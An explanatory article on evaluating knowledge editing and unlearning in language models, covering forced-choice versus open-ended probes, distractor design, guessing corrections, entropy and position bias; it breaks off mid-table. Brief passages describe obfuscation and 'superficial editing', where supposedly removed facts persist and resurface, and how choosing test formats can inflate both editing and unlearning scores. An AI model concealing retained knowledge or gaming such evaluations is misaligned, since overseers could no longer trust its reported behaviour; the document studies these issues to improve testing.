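# Multiple-choice and open-ended tests of whether an edited fact is retained in language and vision models

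## What it means for an edited fact to be retained

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by predicting it piece by piece, and it picks up many facts along the way. For example, a large model given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" will usually continue with "Seattle". Some of these facts go out of date, some were wrong to begin with, and some are private details that the model should never repeat. Retraining the model to fix each one would cost too much, so researchers have developed ways to alter facts in place, and related ways to remove them.

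After a fact in a model is edited, testers have to check whether the model has retained the change. They can use a forced-choice probe, where the model picks from a short list of options, often three, or an open-ended question, where they grade whatever the model writes. The two methods often give different results for the same model, partly because of the tests themselves and partly because researchers use "retained" to mean several different things.

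### Facts and edits

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o): a subject, a relation and an object. The paper's project page gives the example (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). To test whether a model has the fact, the tester turns the subject and relation into a question or an unfinished sentence and checks whether the model supplies the object.

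An edit changes the object of a fact and keeps its subject and relation. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) write this in *MQUAKE* as (s, r, o → o*), as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). Here "Boris Johnson" is the old answer, which the model gave before the edit, and "Rishi Sunak" is the new answer, which the edit should make it give. The edited fact is the subject and relation together with the new answer.

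Neither label indicates whether an answer is true. Sunak has left office too, so this new answer is also out of date, and researchers deliberately make many of their test edits false. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) explains that unedited models often already assign a high score to a true target, so finding that target after an edit is little evidence that the edit worked. If an edit instead places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the answer "Rome" almost certainly came from the edit.

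When a model takes images, part of the question can be in a picture. *ROSE* (2026), which is about editing such models, defines an edit by an image, a text prompt and a target output. For example, a tester might show a photograph of a tower and ask which city it is in. A wrong answer is harder to interpret than in a text-only test, because the model may have failed to identify the tower, and the answer would then be little evidence about the edit.

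Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores: how often the model gives the new answer to the edited question, how often it does so for paraphrases of that question, and how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Meng and colleagues call these efficacy, generalization and specificity, while Pohl and colleagues call them reliability, generalizability and locality. The second score is needed because a model can learn only to repeat one sentence. Meng and colleagues write on their project page that "Knowing differs from saying". A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also send a traveller there to see it. The third score catches an edit that also makes the model place every other landmark in Rome. For image models, *ROSE* extends the paraphrase test to altered pictures that convey the same fact.

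Zhong and colleagues think these checks are too narrow, because editing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. Once the prime minister changes, so should the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" More important here, none of the three scores measures whether the old answer is still somewhere in the model.

### Editing and unlearning

That omission would be unacceptable in unlearning, where only the old answer matters. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a given fact, without teaching it a new answer. The motive is typically privacy, copyright or safety.

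Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, turn this into a condition on the model's uncertainty. One of their examples is the fact that Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. When asked for his birthplace, the model assigns probabilities to possible places, and the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p log p, measures its uncertainty. If there were only three candidate towns, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% would give an entropy of about 0.57 bits, while equal probabilities would give the maximum, about 1.58 bits. Sun and colleagues require the entropy after unlearning to be about the same as in a model trained on all the same data except this one fact. Such a model is rarely available, because making one requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. They therefore also check whether a model that normally admits ignorance now replies that it has no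 information.

The condition separates removing a fact from hiding it, which Sun and colleagues call obfuscation. For example, a developer might train the model on false stories that place Wattenbach's birth in other towns. Probability then moves from Rantzau to a handful of wrong places, but the link to Rantzau remains. If an open-ended question asks where Wattenbach was born, such a model should answer something like "Berlin". If the question offers Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin as choices, it should still pick Rantzau, whereas a model that had lost the fact should assign the three about equal probability. These predictions follow from the paper's definitions, and real models may not match them exactly, but they explain why an unlearning result can depend so heavily on the form of the question.

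Editing and unlearning overlap more than their definitions suggest. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use editing methods to make models forget. They set the new target to the word "dummy", an incorrect answer, or a reply that acknowledges the topic without revealing the information. Pohl and colleagues count unlearning as one possible variety of model editing. The same methods can serve both purposes, but the tests look for different results. When the target is an incorrect answer, a test of editing checks whether the model has adopted it, while a test of unlearning checks whether the correct answer is gone. Evidence that the model has adopted the incorrect answer does not establish that it has lost the correct one.

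### Three questions under one word

The most common question about an edit is whether the new answer survives. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) uses "retention" in this sense. The concern is that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, will erase the edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) call an edit "stable" if the new answer remains after fine-tuning and "erased" if it does not.

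A second question is whether the old answer persists after the edit. Cheng and colleagues list an erased edit about the Indian television programme *Savdhaan India*. The unedited model gave India as the programme's country of origin. The edit changed this to Poland, but after fine-tuning the model answered India again, so the old answer had evidently remained recoverable.

The old fact can also persist while the model gives the new answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for cases where a model seems to have learned the new answer but goes back to the old one under carefully crafted prompts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers an explanation, at least for the editing methods it covers: the original facts remain encoded in the model, and the edit only keeps them out of its answers. Some methods preserve the old fact by design.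 They leave the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and put the new fact in the text that the model reads before the question, so the old answer returns when that text is removed.

The third question is whether the model has lost both answers. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the unedited model gave Paris as the city where Laurent Cars worked. The edit changed this to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model output London. They class this as an erased edit, along with the television programme. The new answer was lost in both cases, but what happened to the old answer was quite different. The London answer also wouldn't meet the strict definition of unlearning, since a model that confidently names a wrong city isn't behaving like one that never learned the fact.

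A model can also hold both the old and the new answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this a "multi-verse" state, in which the model confirms each answer when asked about it separately. Two yes-or-no questions can reveal this state, but a forced-choice probe that lists both answers shows only which one is stronger, because the model has to pick one. Comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers also fails to detect when the model holds neither. The model that says London will still give either Paris or Philadelphia a higher probability than the other, and the comparison will credit it with that answer.

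A statement that a model "retained" a fact is incomplete unless it specifies which answer the model retained and how the tester checked for it.

### Recognition and recall

Psychologists have long distinguished recall tests, in which people produce the answer themselves, from recognition tests, in which they identify it when they see it, as in a multiple-choice exam. Davidson and colleagues apply the distinction to language models and describe it as "remembering a name versus picking it from a list".

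One traditional account holds that recall takes two steps, searching for candidates and then deciding among them, while recognition needs only the decision. *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, a study of human memory, similarly says that a recognition test demands less retrieval because the correct answer is already among the choices. People with amnesia often show a large gap between recall and recognition. According to the review *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, their recognition tends to suffer, but less than their recall. The review also cautions that recall is usually harder for healthy people too, so a lower recall score may reflect the test's difficulty rather than a separate kind of memory. This caution applies equally well to language models. Recall is not always harder, though, since the psychologist Endel Tulving found conditions under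 which people could recall words that they had just failed to recognise.

There is a fairly mechanical reason to expect recognition to be easier for language models. To answer yes or no, or to name one of three options, a model chooses among a few possibilities. To write an answer, it must produce a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), choosing each from its entire vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues point out that the difficulty compounds. Suppose a name takes four tokens and the model gives the right one a probability of 80% at every step. If it draws its tokens according to those probabilities, it will produce the whole name only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

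A hypothetical model shows how the two kinds of test can give different results. Developers have edited it to name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, but the edit has only partly worked. Asked who the prime minister is, with no answer options, the model gives "Boris Johnson" a probability of 35%, "Rishi Sunak" 25%, "Theresa May" 10% and "David Cameron" 5%, with the remainder spread over hundreds of other replies. It answers with the most probable reply, "Boris Johnson", so the edit fails the open-ended test.

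Now the tester offers three options: Sunak, May and Cameron. Assume that the list simply confines the model to these names and leaves their relative strengths alone. Sunak then has 25 parts out of 40, or 62.5%, and the model picks him. The edit has passed. Nothing inside the model has changed between the two tests. The list removed the one competitor that was beating the new answer, and if the tester had included Johnson among the options, the model would have failed again. (Real models are less tidy, since the options are themselves text that the model reads, and reading them can shift its preferences.)

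The two tests can also disagree about unlearning, but with the results reversed. Suppose a model should have forgotten Boris Johnson. If its most probable reply to the open question is "I don't know", with "Boris Johnson" a distant second, it passes the open-ended test. But when it has to choose from three prime ministers, including Johnson, with no option to decline, it picks Johnson and fails.

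Any format that makes an answer easier to find will make editing look better and unlearning look worse, because picking the new answer counts as a success after an edit, while picking the old answer counts as a failure after unlearning. For example, a model might produce the answer being tested for on 40 out of 100 open-ended questions, but pick it on 70 when it appears in a list. If these are new answers after editing, the success rate rises from 40% to 70%. If they are old answers after unlearning, the share of facts that seem forgotten falls from 60% to 30%. A developer could therefore get better scores for both by testing edits with lists and unlearning with open-ended questions.

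However, some of those 70 picks may be luck. A model that retained none of the hundred facts and chose at random among three options would still pick the answer of interest about 33 times.

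## How a three-option question is built and scored

How much luck affects a forced-choice score depends on which options the tester lists and how the tester reads off the model's choice. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about the birthplace of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, with the options (A) Vienna, (B) Rantzau, a village in northern Germany, and (C) Berlin.

### The stem and the key

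The stem, as exam writers call it, is the question that comes before the options. Without the options, it can serve as an open-ended question. Sun and colleagues build their items by adding options to an open-ended question. A comparison of the two formats should use the same stem in both, because a difference in wording could explain a gap in the scores.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a system that generates questions about edited and unlearned facts, shows how much stems can vary. For the discovery of the DNA double helix, a direct question asks for the year, and a reverse question gives the year 1953 and asks for the molecule. These test different steps, and a model may answer one correctly but not the other. A "conflict" question tells the model that some sources give 1952 and others 1953, then asks which is right. That stem gives the model candidate answers before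 the list of options.

The key depends on what the tester wants to know. In a test of unlearning, the key is the old answer, Rantzau. If a developer had edited the model to place Wattenbach's birth in Vienna, a test of whether the edit held would use Vienna as the key. The question and its options could be the same in both cases. The word "accuracy" can mislead in this field because it usually means the share of true answers, and after a deliberately false edit the true answer is the old one.

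### Where the distractors come from

Sun and colleagues draw wrong options from two pools. One contains decoys, false answers that appeared in the training meant to hide the fact. The other contains false answers that the training never used. In the illustration Berlin seems to be the decoy, since it is what the obfuscated model answers to the open-ended question, and Vienna the unused answer. (The items they actually scored had five options: the true answer, one decoy and three unused answers.)

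The decoy helps explain why a model misses the key. If most of its wrong answers are the decoy, Berlin, the training has probably taught it a replacement. If they are spread evenly over the wrong options, the model seems more likely to have lost the fact. Sun and colleagues therefore record the decoy's probability separately.

In a test of editing, the most important distractor is the old answer when the new one is the key, or the reverse. For the imaginary edit from Rantzau to Vienna, a tester could write three different items, using Berlin and Geneva as answers that are not part of the edit.

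| Options listed | If the model picks Vienna (new) | If the model picks Rantzau (old) |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, Berlin, Geneva | The new answer beats two unused ones, but the old answer may be stronger still | Not available |
| Rantzau, Berlin, Geneva | Not available | The old answer beats two unused ones, but the new answer may be stronger still |
| Vienna, Rantzau, Berlin | The new answer beats the old one | The old answer beats the new one |

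Including the rival changes the item from a rough test of whether the model has learned the answer to a test of which of two answers it gives the higher probability, and the difference can be very slight. One model might give the new answer, Vienna, a probability of 45% and the old answer, Rantzau, 40%, while another gives them 45% and 1%. Both would pick Vienna from a list containing both towns, so the item would not show how much the models differ on Rantzau. Two separate items without the rival would show this. Both models would pick Vienna over Berlin and Geneva, but only the first could be relied on to pick Rantzau over the same two cities.

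It isn't always obvious which kind of item a test contains. Luo and colleagues print a four-option question that offers 1953, 1955, 1962 and 1947 as the year the double helix was discovered. This list happens to contain both the old and the new answer for an edit from 1953 to 1955, which they use as an example elsewhere. For an edit from 1953 to 1960, it would contain the old answer but not the new one. They also write "comparison" questions that offer just two candidates, such as 1953 or 1955, to see whether the model consistently prefers the updated fact.

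### Checking the distractors

An unused distractor should be the same type of thing as the key. If the alternatives to Rantzau were "1887" and "a violin", any model that understood the question could pick the key. Names can also give clues. Wattenbach sounds German, which would count against Lyon but not much against Vienna or Berlin. The item still has a weakness, because the key is a village and the other two options are famous capitals, so a model that picks the most familiar name will miss the key.

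Luo and colleagues make their distractors by paraphrase and by entity substitution, which swaps the answer for something of the same kind. They check that each item has four options and one correct answer, that its facts match the knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) behind the question, and that the distractors are plausible but wrong. They also check samples by hand and compare machine-written distractors with encyclopedias. If an edit replaces a true fact with a false one, the new answer will count as an error when checked against an encyclopedia. Luo and colleagues keep separate sets of questions for before and after the edit.

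Flawed options change the chance level as well as the difficulty. In *KNIGHT*, another system for generating questions, Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) require that only one option be correct, that no options overlap and that the source material support the key. They warn that violations inflate chance performance. If the options were Rantzau, Holstein (the region around it) and Berlin, two of the three would be defensible, and a random guess would succeed two times in three.

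Checking automatically whether a distractor is tempting is harder. *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs*, a 2016 paper on automatic question writing, reports a test using items with one correct answer and two distractors. The researchers generated 10,000 such items and kept the 400 whose distractors differed most in estimated confusability. Five crowd workers judged each item, and their majority agreed with the estimate on 76% of them. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so the estimator was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, even on items selected to make the difference clear.

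Items can also leak their answers in ways that readers don't notice. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictitious authors from an existing unlearning dataset. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before that dataset existed, on some of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Knowing about one invented author should not help with another, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A tester can therefore get a better baseline than nominal chance by giving the same items to a model that never learned the facts.

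Distractors are also useful when the model never sees a list of options. *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors*, a project of the French telecoms company Orange, addresses tests that ask the model to finish a sentence. A model could reasonably continue "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" with a year or with "a small village", and someone would have to judge each reply. Comparing the correct answer's probability with those of selected distractors avoids that problem. Orange applies distractor-based assessment to real changes, found by comparing snapshots of the public database Wikidata from different dates. It considers earlier evaluations too dependent on synthetic edits and says they often overestimate how well updates succeed.

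### Offering "I am uncertain"

A tester can replace the unused answer with an option to decline. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the old answer, the new answer and "I am uncertain / not sure". The prompt permits the last choice only if the model is truly uncertain. This means a model that has lost both answers doesn't have to choose one of them.

Offering an "uncertain" option means the item no longer has a fixed chance level. Two models that know equally little can score differently, because one that always guesses between the other two answers is right half the time, while one that always declines scores zero. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies exam scoring schemes to 31 models, reports that GPT-5 models rarely abstain while Command-R+, a weaker model with public weights, often does. The share of "uncertain" picks after an edit is therefore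 hard to interpret without the same model's share before it.

The extra option can also change how the model chooses between the other two. Gu and colleagues tested their templates on an unedited Llama model with eight billion parameters. It picked the intended new answer about 40% of the time when the old answer was the only alternative, and about 50% of the time when "uncertain" was also listed. If the extra option had only taken picks from the other two, the new answer's share could not have risen. The three-option prompt also included a sentence allowing the model to decline, so the option itself may not be the whole cause.

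### Reading the choice from a letter

The most direct method is to let the model write a reply and look for a letter in it. This resembles ordinary use, but the tester needs a rule for replies that contain no letter. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items, choosing the key in 30 of them, and refuses the other 40. Its score is 30% if refusals count as misses, which is slightly below the 33% expected by chance with three options, but 50% if the tester drops them.

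Letter scoring always produces a choice. The tester shows the model the stem and the lettered options, then picks whichever of A, B and C is most probable as the next token. Feng and colleagues write this as choosing the letter ℓ with the highest Pr(ℓ | p), where p is the full prompt, including the options. If A, B and C have probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, the method records A, even though 90% of the probability lies elsewhere, perhaps on the opening word of a refusal. Feng and colleagues also use a stricter rule, which counts the correct letter only if it is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. *Anosognosia in LLMs*, a 2026 paper that asks models about the numerical precision they run at, rejects first-token probabilities because they often don't match what a model writes.

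A lettered list also requires the model to match its answer to a label, which small models can find difficult. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of testing models during their initial training. Scoring the answer text without showing a list worked better for models with two billion parameters, while lettered lists became increasingly competitive at seven billion and above. A small model may therefore get a lettered question wrong even when it has the fact. Including questions about facts the model certainly knows would reveal this problem.

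### Scoring the answer text

Text scoring compares the answers themselves. The tester gives the model the question followed by "Rantzau" and reads off the probability of each token in the name, given the question and the name's earlier tokens. This method is called teacher forcing, and it means the model doesn't have to write the name. The tester adds the logarithms of these probabilities to get the log-probability of the whole name, then does the same for Vienna and Berlin.

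The prompt may or may not list the options. Qian and colleagues call the version without a list the cloze formulation, and the version with an unlettered list the hybrid. The earlier example about British prime ministers made the simplifying assumption that listing the options doesn't change the relative strengths of the answers. This holds exactly in the cloze version, because the prompt doesn't include the distractors.

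Longer answers are at a disadvantage because each additional token can only lower the probability of the whole answer. For example, if "Rantzau" takes three tokens with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, the whole name has a probability of 4.5%. "Vienna" and "Berlin" take one token each, with probabilities of 5% and 8%. The table gives the scores under four rules, and the highest score wins under each.

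| Scoring rule | Rantzau | Vienna | Berlin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −3.10 | −3.00 | −2.53 | Berlin |
| Average per token | −1.03 | −3.00 | −2.53 | Rantzau |
| Average per character | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.42 | Berlin |
| Total minus log-probability without the question | 8.41 | 1.61 | 1.39 | Rantzau |

Feng and colleagues average the log-probability over the length of the answer. Averaging per token can overcorrect for length, because the tokens after the first piece of an unusual name are often easy to predict and raise the average. Qian and colleagues include dividing by the number of characters as one of their scoring options.

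The last row uses a different correction, based on pointwise mutual information. It subtracts the log of the answer's probability without the question, which is assumed here to be 0.001% for Rantzau, 1% for Vienna and 2% for Berlin. This removes the advantage of common names. It can also favour a rare name too strongly, because any question about a German's birthplace makes German villages more likely, whether or not the model can identify the right one.

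*Anosognosia in LLMs* avoids the length problem by giving all options the same format and number of tokens, as with "16-bit". For place names, a tester could look for wrong options that have the same number of tokens as the correct answer.

These choices can change the result. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two setups that differed in question format, length correction and several other details, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other. Feng and colleagues found that letter and text scoring can also give different results for unlearned models.

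### Correcting for guesses

However the tester reads the choices, some picks of the key will be guesses. Assume that a model retains a share k of the facts, always picks the key for those, and picks at random for the rest. The expected share of key picks, p, is then

p = k + (1 − k)/3, which rearranges to k = (3p − 1)/2.

A score of 50% on a three-option test implies that the model retained 25% of the facts. Out of 100 facts, it retained 25 and answers the other 75 at random, getting a third of those, another 25, right. With n options and a score of p, the share retained is k = (np − 1)/(n − 1), so 50% on a five-option test would imply 37.5%.

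Examiners make the same correction by deducting points. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, a simulation study of medical exams, describes formula scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(n − 1) for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. With three options the deduction is half a point, so 50 right and 50 wrong answers score 50 − 25 = 25. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, subtracts the chance level from each item's score and rescales the result. For three options, this also gives one point for a right answer and minus half a point for a wrong one.

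Qian and colleagues set negative results to zero in their version. Doing so with edited facts would discard useful information, because a score far below one third means the model systematically picks an option other than the key, quite possibly the rival.

Luck can change the score on a small test considerably. On 100 items, a score from guessing has a standard error of √(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ 100), or 4.7 percentage points, so a model that has retained nothing can easily score anywhere between about 24% and 43%. Correcting for guessing multiplies the standard error by 1.5. A raw score of 40% becomes an estimate of 10% retained, with a standard error of about 7 points. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

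### When the correction fails

The formula depends on strong assumptions. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of exam scoring methods, reports that a version for true-or-false questions has drawn criticism since it appeared in 1920, mainly because it assumes people either know an answer completely or guess blindly. It also treats every wrong answer as a guess.

Partial knowledge violates the assumption of blind guessing. A model might have lost Wattenbach's birthplace but still associate him with northern Germany, which rules out Vienna. Its chance of guessing Rantzau then rises from one third to one half. If it could rule out one distractor on every item, it would score 50%, and its estimated retention under the formula would be a quarter of the facts, even if it had fully retained none.

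Including the old answer as an option breaks the formula's assumption that wrong answers are guesses. Suppose a model firmly holds the new answer for 40 of 100 edited facts and the old answer for the other 60, so it never guesses. Offered both answers and an unused one, it picks the new answer 40 times, and the formula gives a retention rate of 10% when the true rate is 40%.

For such items, reporting how often the model picked each type of option is more informative. The number of times it picked the unused answer also gives a rough estimate of how often it guessed. Suppose that on 100 questions a model picks the new answer 55 times, the old one 33 times and the unused one 12 times. If its guesses are spread evenly across the three options, about 36 picks were guesses, 12 on each option. That leaves about 43 facts for which the model holds the new answer and 21 for which it holds the old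 one. The estimate will be wrong if the unused answers are easy to rule out.

Other scoring schemes are meant to measure partial knowledge directly. *Check The Scoreboard* includes elimination scoring, in which the model names the options it considers wrong. It scores the share of distractors it eliminates, or nothing if it eliminates the right answer. Under "answer until correct", the model tries again after each miss, and with three options it scores 1, ½ or 0 depending on whether it needs one, two or three attempts. A second attempt could reveal more about an edited fact. A model that names Vienna and then, when told this is wrong, names Rantzau rather than Berlin still ranks the old answer above an unused one. Such follow-up questions work less well with weaker models, which more often eliminate an answer they had chosen when asked in the ordinary way.

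### Entropy over the options

Recording only the winning option discards the margin. A model that gives the three towns 34%, 33% and 33% gets the same mark as one that gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. Sun and colleagues therefore also rescale the letter probabilities to add up to 1 and calculate their entropy, using natural logarithms.

For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms (−p ln p) are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90 nats. The maximum for three options is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which equals the 1.58 bits given earlier. The maximum for the five-option items that Sun and colleagues scored is ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

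A model can favor one option even when the entropy is 0.90, which is 82% of the maximum. If the 0.6 belongs to Rantzau, the old answer is twice as probable as its closest competitor, and taking the model's top choice will give the old answer every time. The entropy would be the same if the 0.6 belonged to Berlin, so it needs to be read together with the probability of the key.

Rescaling can also hide how little probability the model gave the letters in total. Letter probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1% become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although the model had a 90% chance of writing something else. Sun and colleagues note, though, that the letters account for nearly all the probability in their setting. High entropy may also simply mean that the distractors are good, and Amanlou and colleagues use it to measure distractor quality. For unlearning, the relevant evidence is how much entropy rises on the same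 items after the fact is supposedly removed.

### The six option orders

Three options can appear in six orders, and a model's choice may depend on the order as well as on the fact. Many models favour certain positions or letters. The table shows how two hypothetical models would answer the Wattenbach item. One always picks the first option. The other rules out Vienna and then picks whichever remaining town comes first.

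| Order | Always picks the first option | Rules out Vienna, then picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, Rantzau, Berlin | Vienna | **Rantzau** |
| Vienna, Berlin, Rantzau | Vienna | Berlin |
| Rantzau, Vienna, Berlin | **Rantzau** | **Rantzau** |
| Rantzau, Berlin, Vienna | **Rantzau** | **Rantzau** |
| Berlin, Vienna, Rantzau | Berlin | Berlin |
| Berlin, Rantzau, Vienna | Berlin | Berlin |

The model that always picks the first option is right in two of the six orders, which is chance level. The model that rules out Vienna is right in three. Sun and colleagues print the correct answer as option B, so a model that always answered B would pass. If a tester put the correct answer in the same position in every question, a model that always picks the same position could score 0% or 100% without retaining anything. Shuffling the options brings that model's average to about 33%, but does not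 show which of its correct picks came from position alone.

A tester can ask each item with its three options in all six orders and count the fact as retained only if the model picks the correct option every time. A model guessing independently each time would pass with probability (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%. If it could rule out one wrong option, the probability would rise to (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, a 2025 paper, makes the same kind of calculation for repeated five-option questions, where the probability of ten correct guesses in a row is about one in ten million.

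These small probabilities hold only if the guesses are independent, and a language model's guesses often are not. A model that has no information about Wattenbach but always picks the most familiar city will pick Berlin in all six orders. On other items, the most familiar option will be the key. If that happened on a third of the items, the model would pass a third of the test even under the strictest rule. Changing the order removes luck from the position of the options but not from their content. For the same reason, 100 items in six orders count as 100 items, not 600, when calculating the standard error.

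Order affects entropy as well. A model that always picks the first option with complete confidence has an entropy of zero in every order, which looks like certain knowledge. If the tester first averages each town's probability over the six orders, every town gets one third and the entropy is 1.10, the maximum. When six runs per item are too many, three can put the key in each position once: Vienna–Rantzau–Berlin, Rantzau–Berlin–Vienna and Berlin–Vienna–Rantzau. The model that always picks the first option is then right in one run out of three.

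## Tests of bias in the multiple-choice format

Many models favour one answer position, though few pick it every time. Researchers test for such biases by moving the correct answer, relabelling the options or hiding the question. Most of these tests use ordinary exam questions rather than edited facts, so any conclusion about retention scores is an inference.

### Letter bias and position bias

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models, all now several generations old. In one test, they moved every correct answer in MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions, to the same letter. Meta's LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every one at D. Falcon-40B-Instruct, however, scored highest when the correct answers were at D (69.1%), and GPT-3.5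 Turbo when they were at C (74.2%).

In an ordinary list, B always labels the second option, so a preference for B could come from the letter or from the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and the preference would either follow the letter B or stay with the second position. They also removed the letters and had the models choose among the answer texts, which leaves only position as a possible source of the preference.

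Zheng and colleagues calculated how often a model is right when the correct answer is at A, at B and so on, and used the standard deviation of those percentages to measure bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that the letters caused most of the bias. But without letters, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, and two Llama 2 models had slightly more bias on MMLU than with letters. Removing letters also usually lowered accuracy, so the researchers advise against it as a remedy. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to consider the options fairly didn't reduce its bias (6.1 points).

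Their own correction, PriDe, treats the probability of a letter as the product of a general preference for that letter and a belief in the answer behind it. On a small sample of questions, perhaps 5%, the tester rotates the options so that each answer appears once behind each letter. Averaging a letter's log-probability over the rotations cancels out the answers, because every letter has carried all of them. What remains, rescaled to add up to 1, is the preference for each letter. For the other questions, the tester divides by that preference:

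P(answer) ∝ P(its letter, as observed) / P(its letter, in general).

Suppose Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin are at A, B and C, and a model gives the letters 50%, 40% and 10%. If the rotations showed a general preference of 50% for A and 25% each for B and C, dividing the model's probabilities by these preferences gives 1, 1.6 and 0.4. These rescale to about 33%, 53% and 13%, which changes the choice from Vienna to Rantzau. The method assumes that the order of the options doesn't affect the model's underlying probability for each answer, and that letter preferences are similar from question to question. Zheng and colleagues found that estimates from one subject worked reasonably well on others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

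Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, disputed the diagnosis. They repeated a version of the shuffling test on 11 models and found it inconclusive because the change in bias varied widely between models. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order, including a section sign and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled either the symbols or the answer texts. The models were still biased, and the bias changed unpredictably. They could not determine how much of the bias came from the letters and how much from the positions.

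This matters if a tester hopes to eliminate the bias by removing the letters, but much less if the tester rotates the answers. Rotating the answers under fixed letters changes the correct answer's letter and position together, so averaging over the rotations balances out both. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a paper on position bias in audio models, reports that such averaging consistently reduces bias but requires more computation.

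If the answer options are not rotated, the effect of bias on a retention score depends on where the correct answers are placed. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, Llama 2 7B normally scored 41.8%, but it scored 66.4% when every correct answer was at A and 23.4% when every correct answer was at D. Because 23.4% is below the 25% expected by chance with four options, a tester who put all the correct answers at D would conclude that the model had retained nothing.

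Spreading the keys evenly removes most of this distortion. The four results for LLaMA-30B average 53.4%, almost the same as its ordinary score. A biased model still misses some questions it could have answered, and Zheng and colleagues found that correcting the bias usually raised accuracy. A balanced test therefore probably understates retention somewhat, making edits look weaker and unlearning more thorough.

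### Position effects in newer models

In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) measured models' position preferences without real questions, by repeatedly telling them to choose one of several randomly generated, meaningless options and counting how often they chose each position. They then placed correct answers to MMLU questions only where a model's measured bias was low. The accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

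The SCOPE method places the correct answer in each position with a probability inversely proportional to the model's preference for that position. Suppose a model picks three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time when guessing. SCOPE would put the correct answer in those positions about 19%, 32% and 48% of the time, and the model would guess right only 29% of the time. SCOPE therefore overcorrects, since even placement would make the model guess right one third of the time whatever its preferences.

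The overcorrection can be extreme. Jeong and colleagues report a guessing rate of 0.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, where spreading the correct answers evenly across positions would give 25%. Nearly all the correct answers must have been put in positions that the model almost never picked on the meaningless prompts. An unlearned model tested this way could score far below nominal chance because of where the correct answers were placed.

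Jeong and colleagues found that either removing the labels or shuffling the options left Haiku's accuracy at about 65% to 67%, but doing both cut it to 23.8%, slightly below chance. They infer that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts. A fault in matching unlabelled replies to shuffled options would produce the same figure, and seems at least as likely because either change alone did little harm.

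Position also affects which wrong answer a model picks. In the ordinary layout, Haiku chose the distractor most similar to the correct answer 42.2% of the time, apparently as a share of its errors. When that distractor was not next to the correct answer, the figure was 33.4%, though Haiku's accuracy hardly changed. Testers who count how often a model picks the old answer or a decoy should therefore rotate those options as well as the correct answer.

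In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams with the correct answer in each of the four positions. Some models avoided option D, but the test could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position. The correct answers were already spread fairly evenly across positions in the original exams, and the models' scores on the original order were very close to their averages over the four placements.

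Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the widest recent audit, reported in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then B, C and D, and recorded the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. The table gives this gap in percentage points. "Examples" means the prompt contained five solved questions, and "reasoning" means it asked the model to work step by step.

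| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
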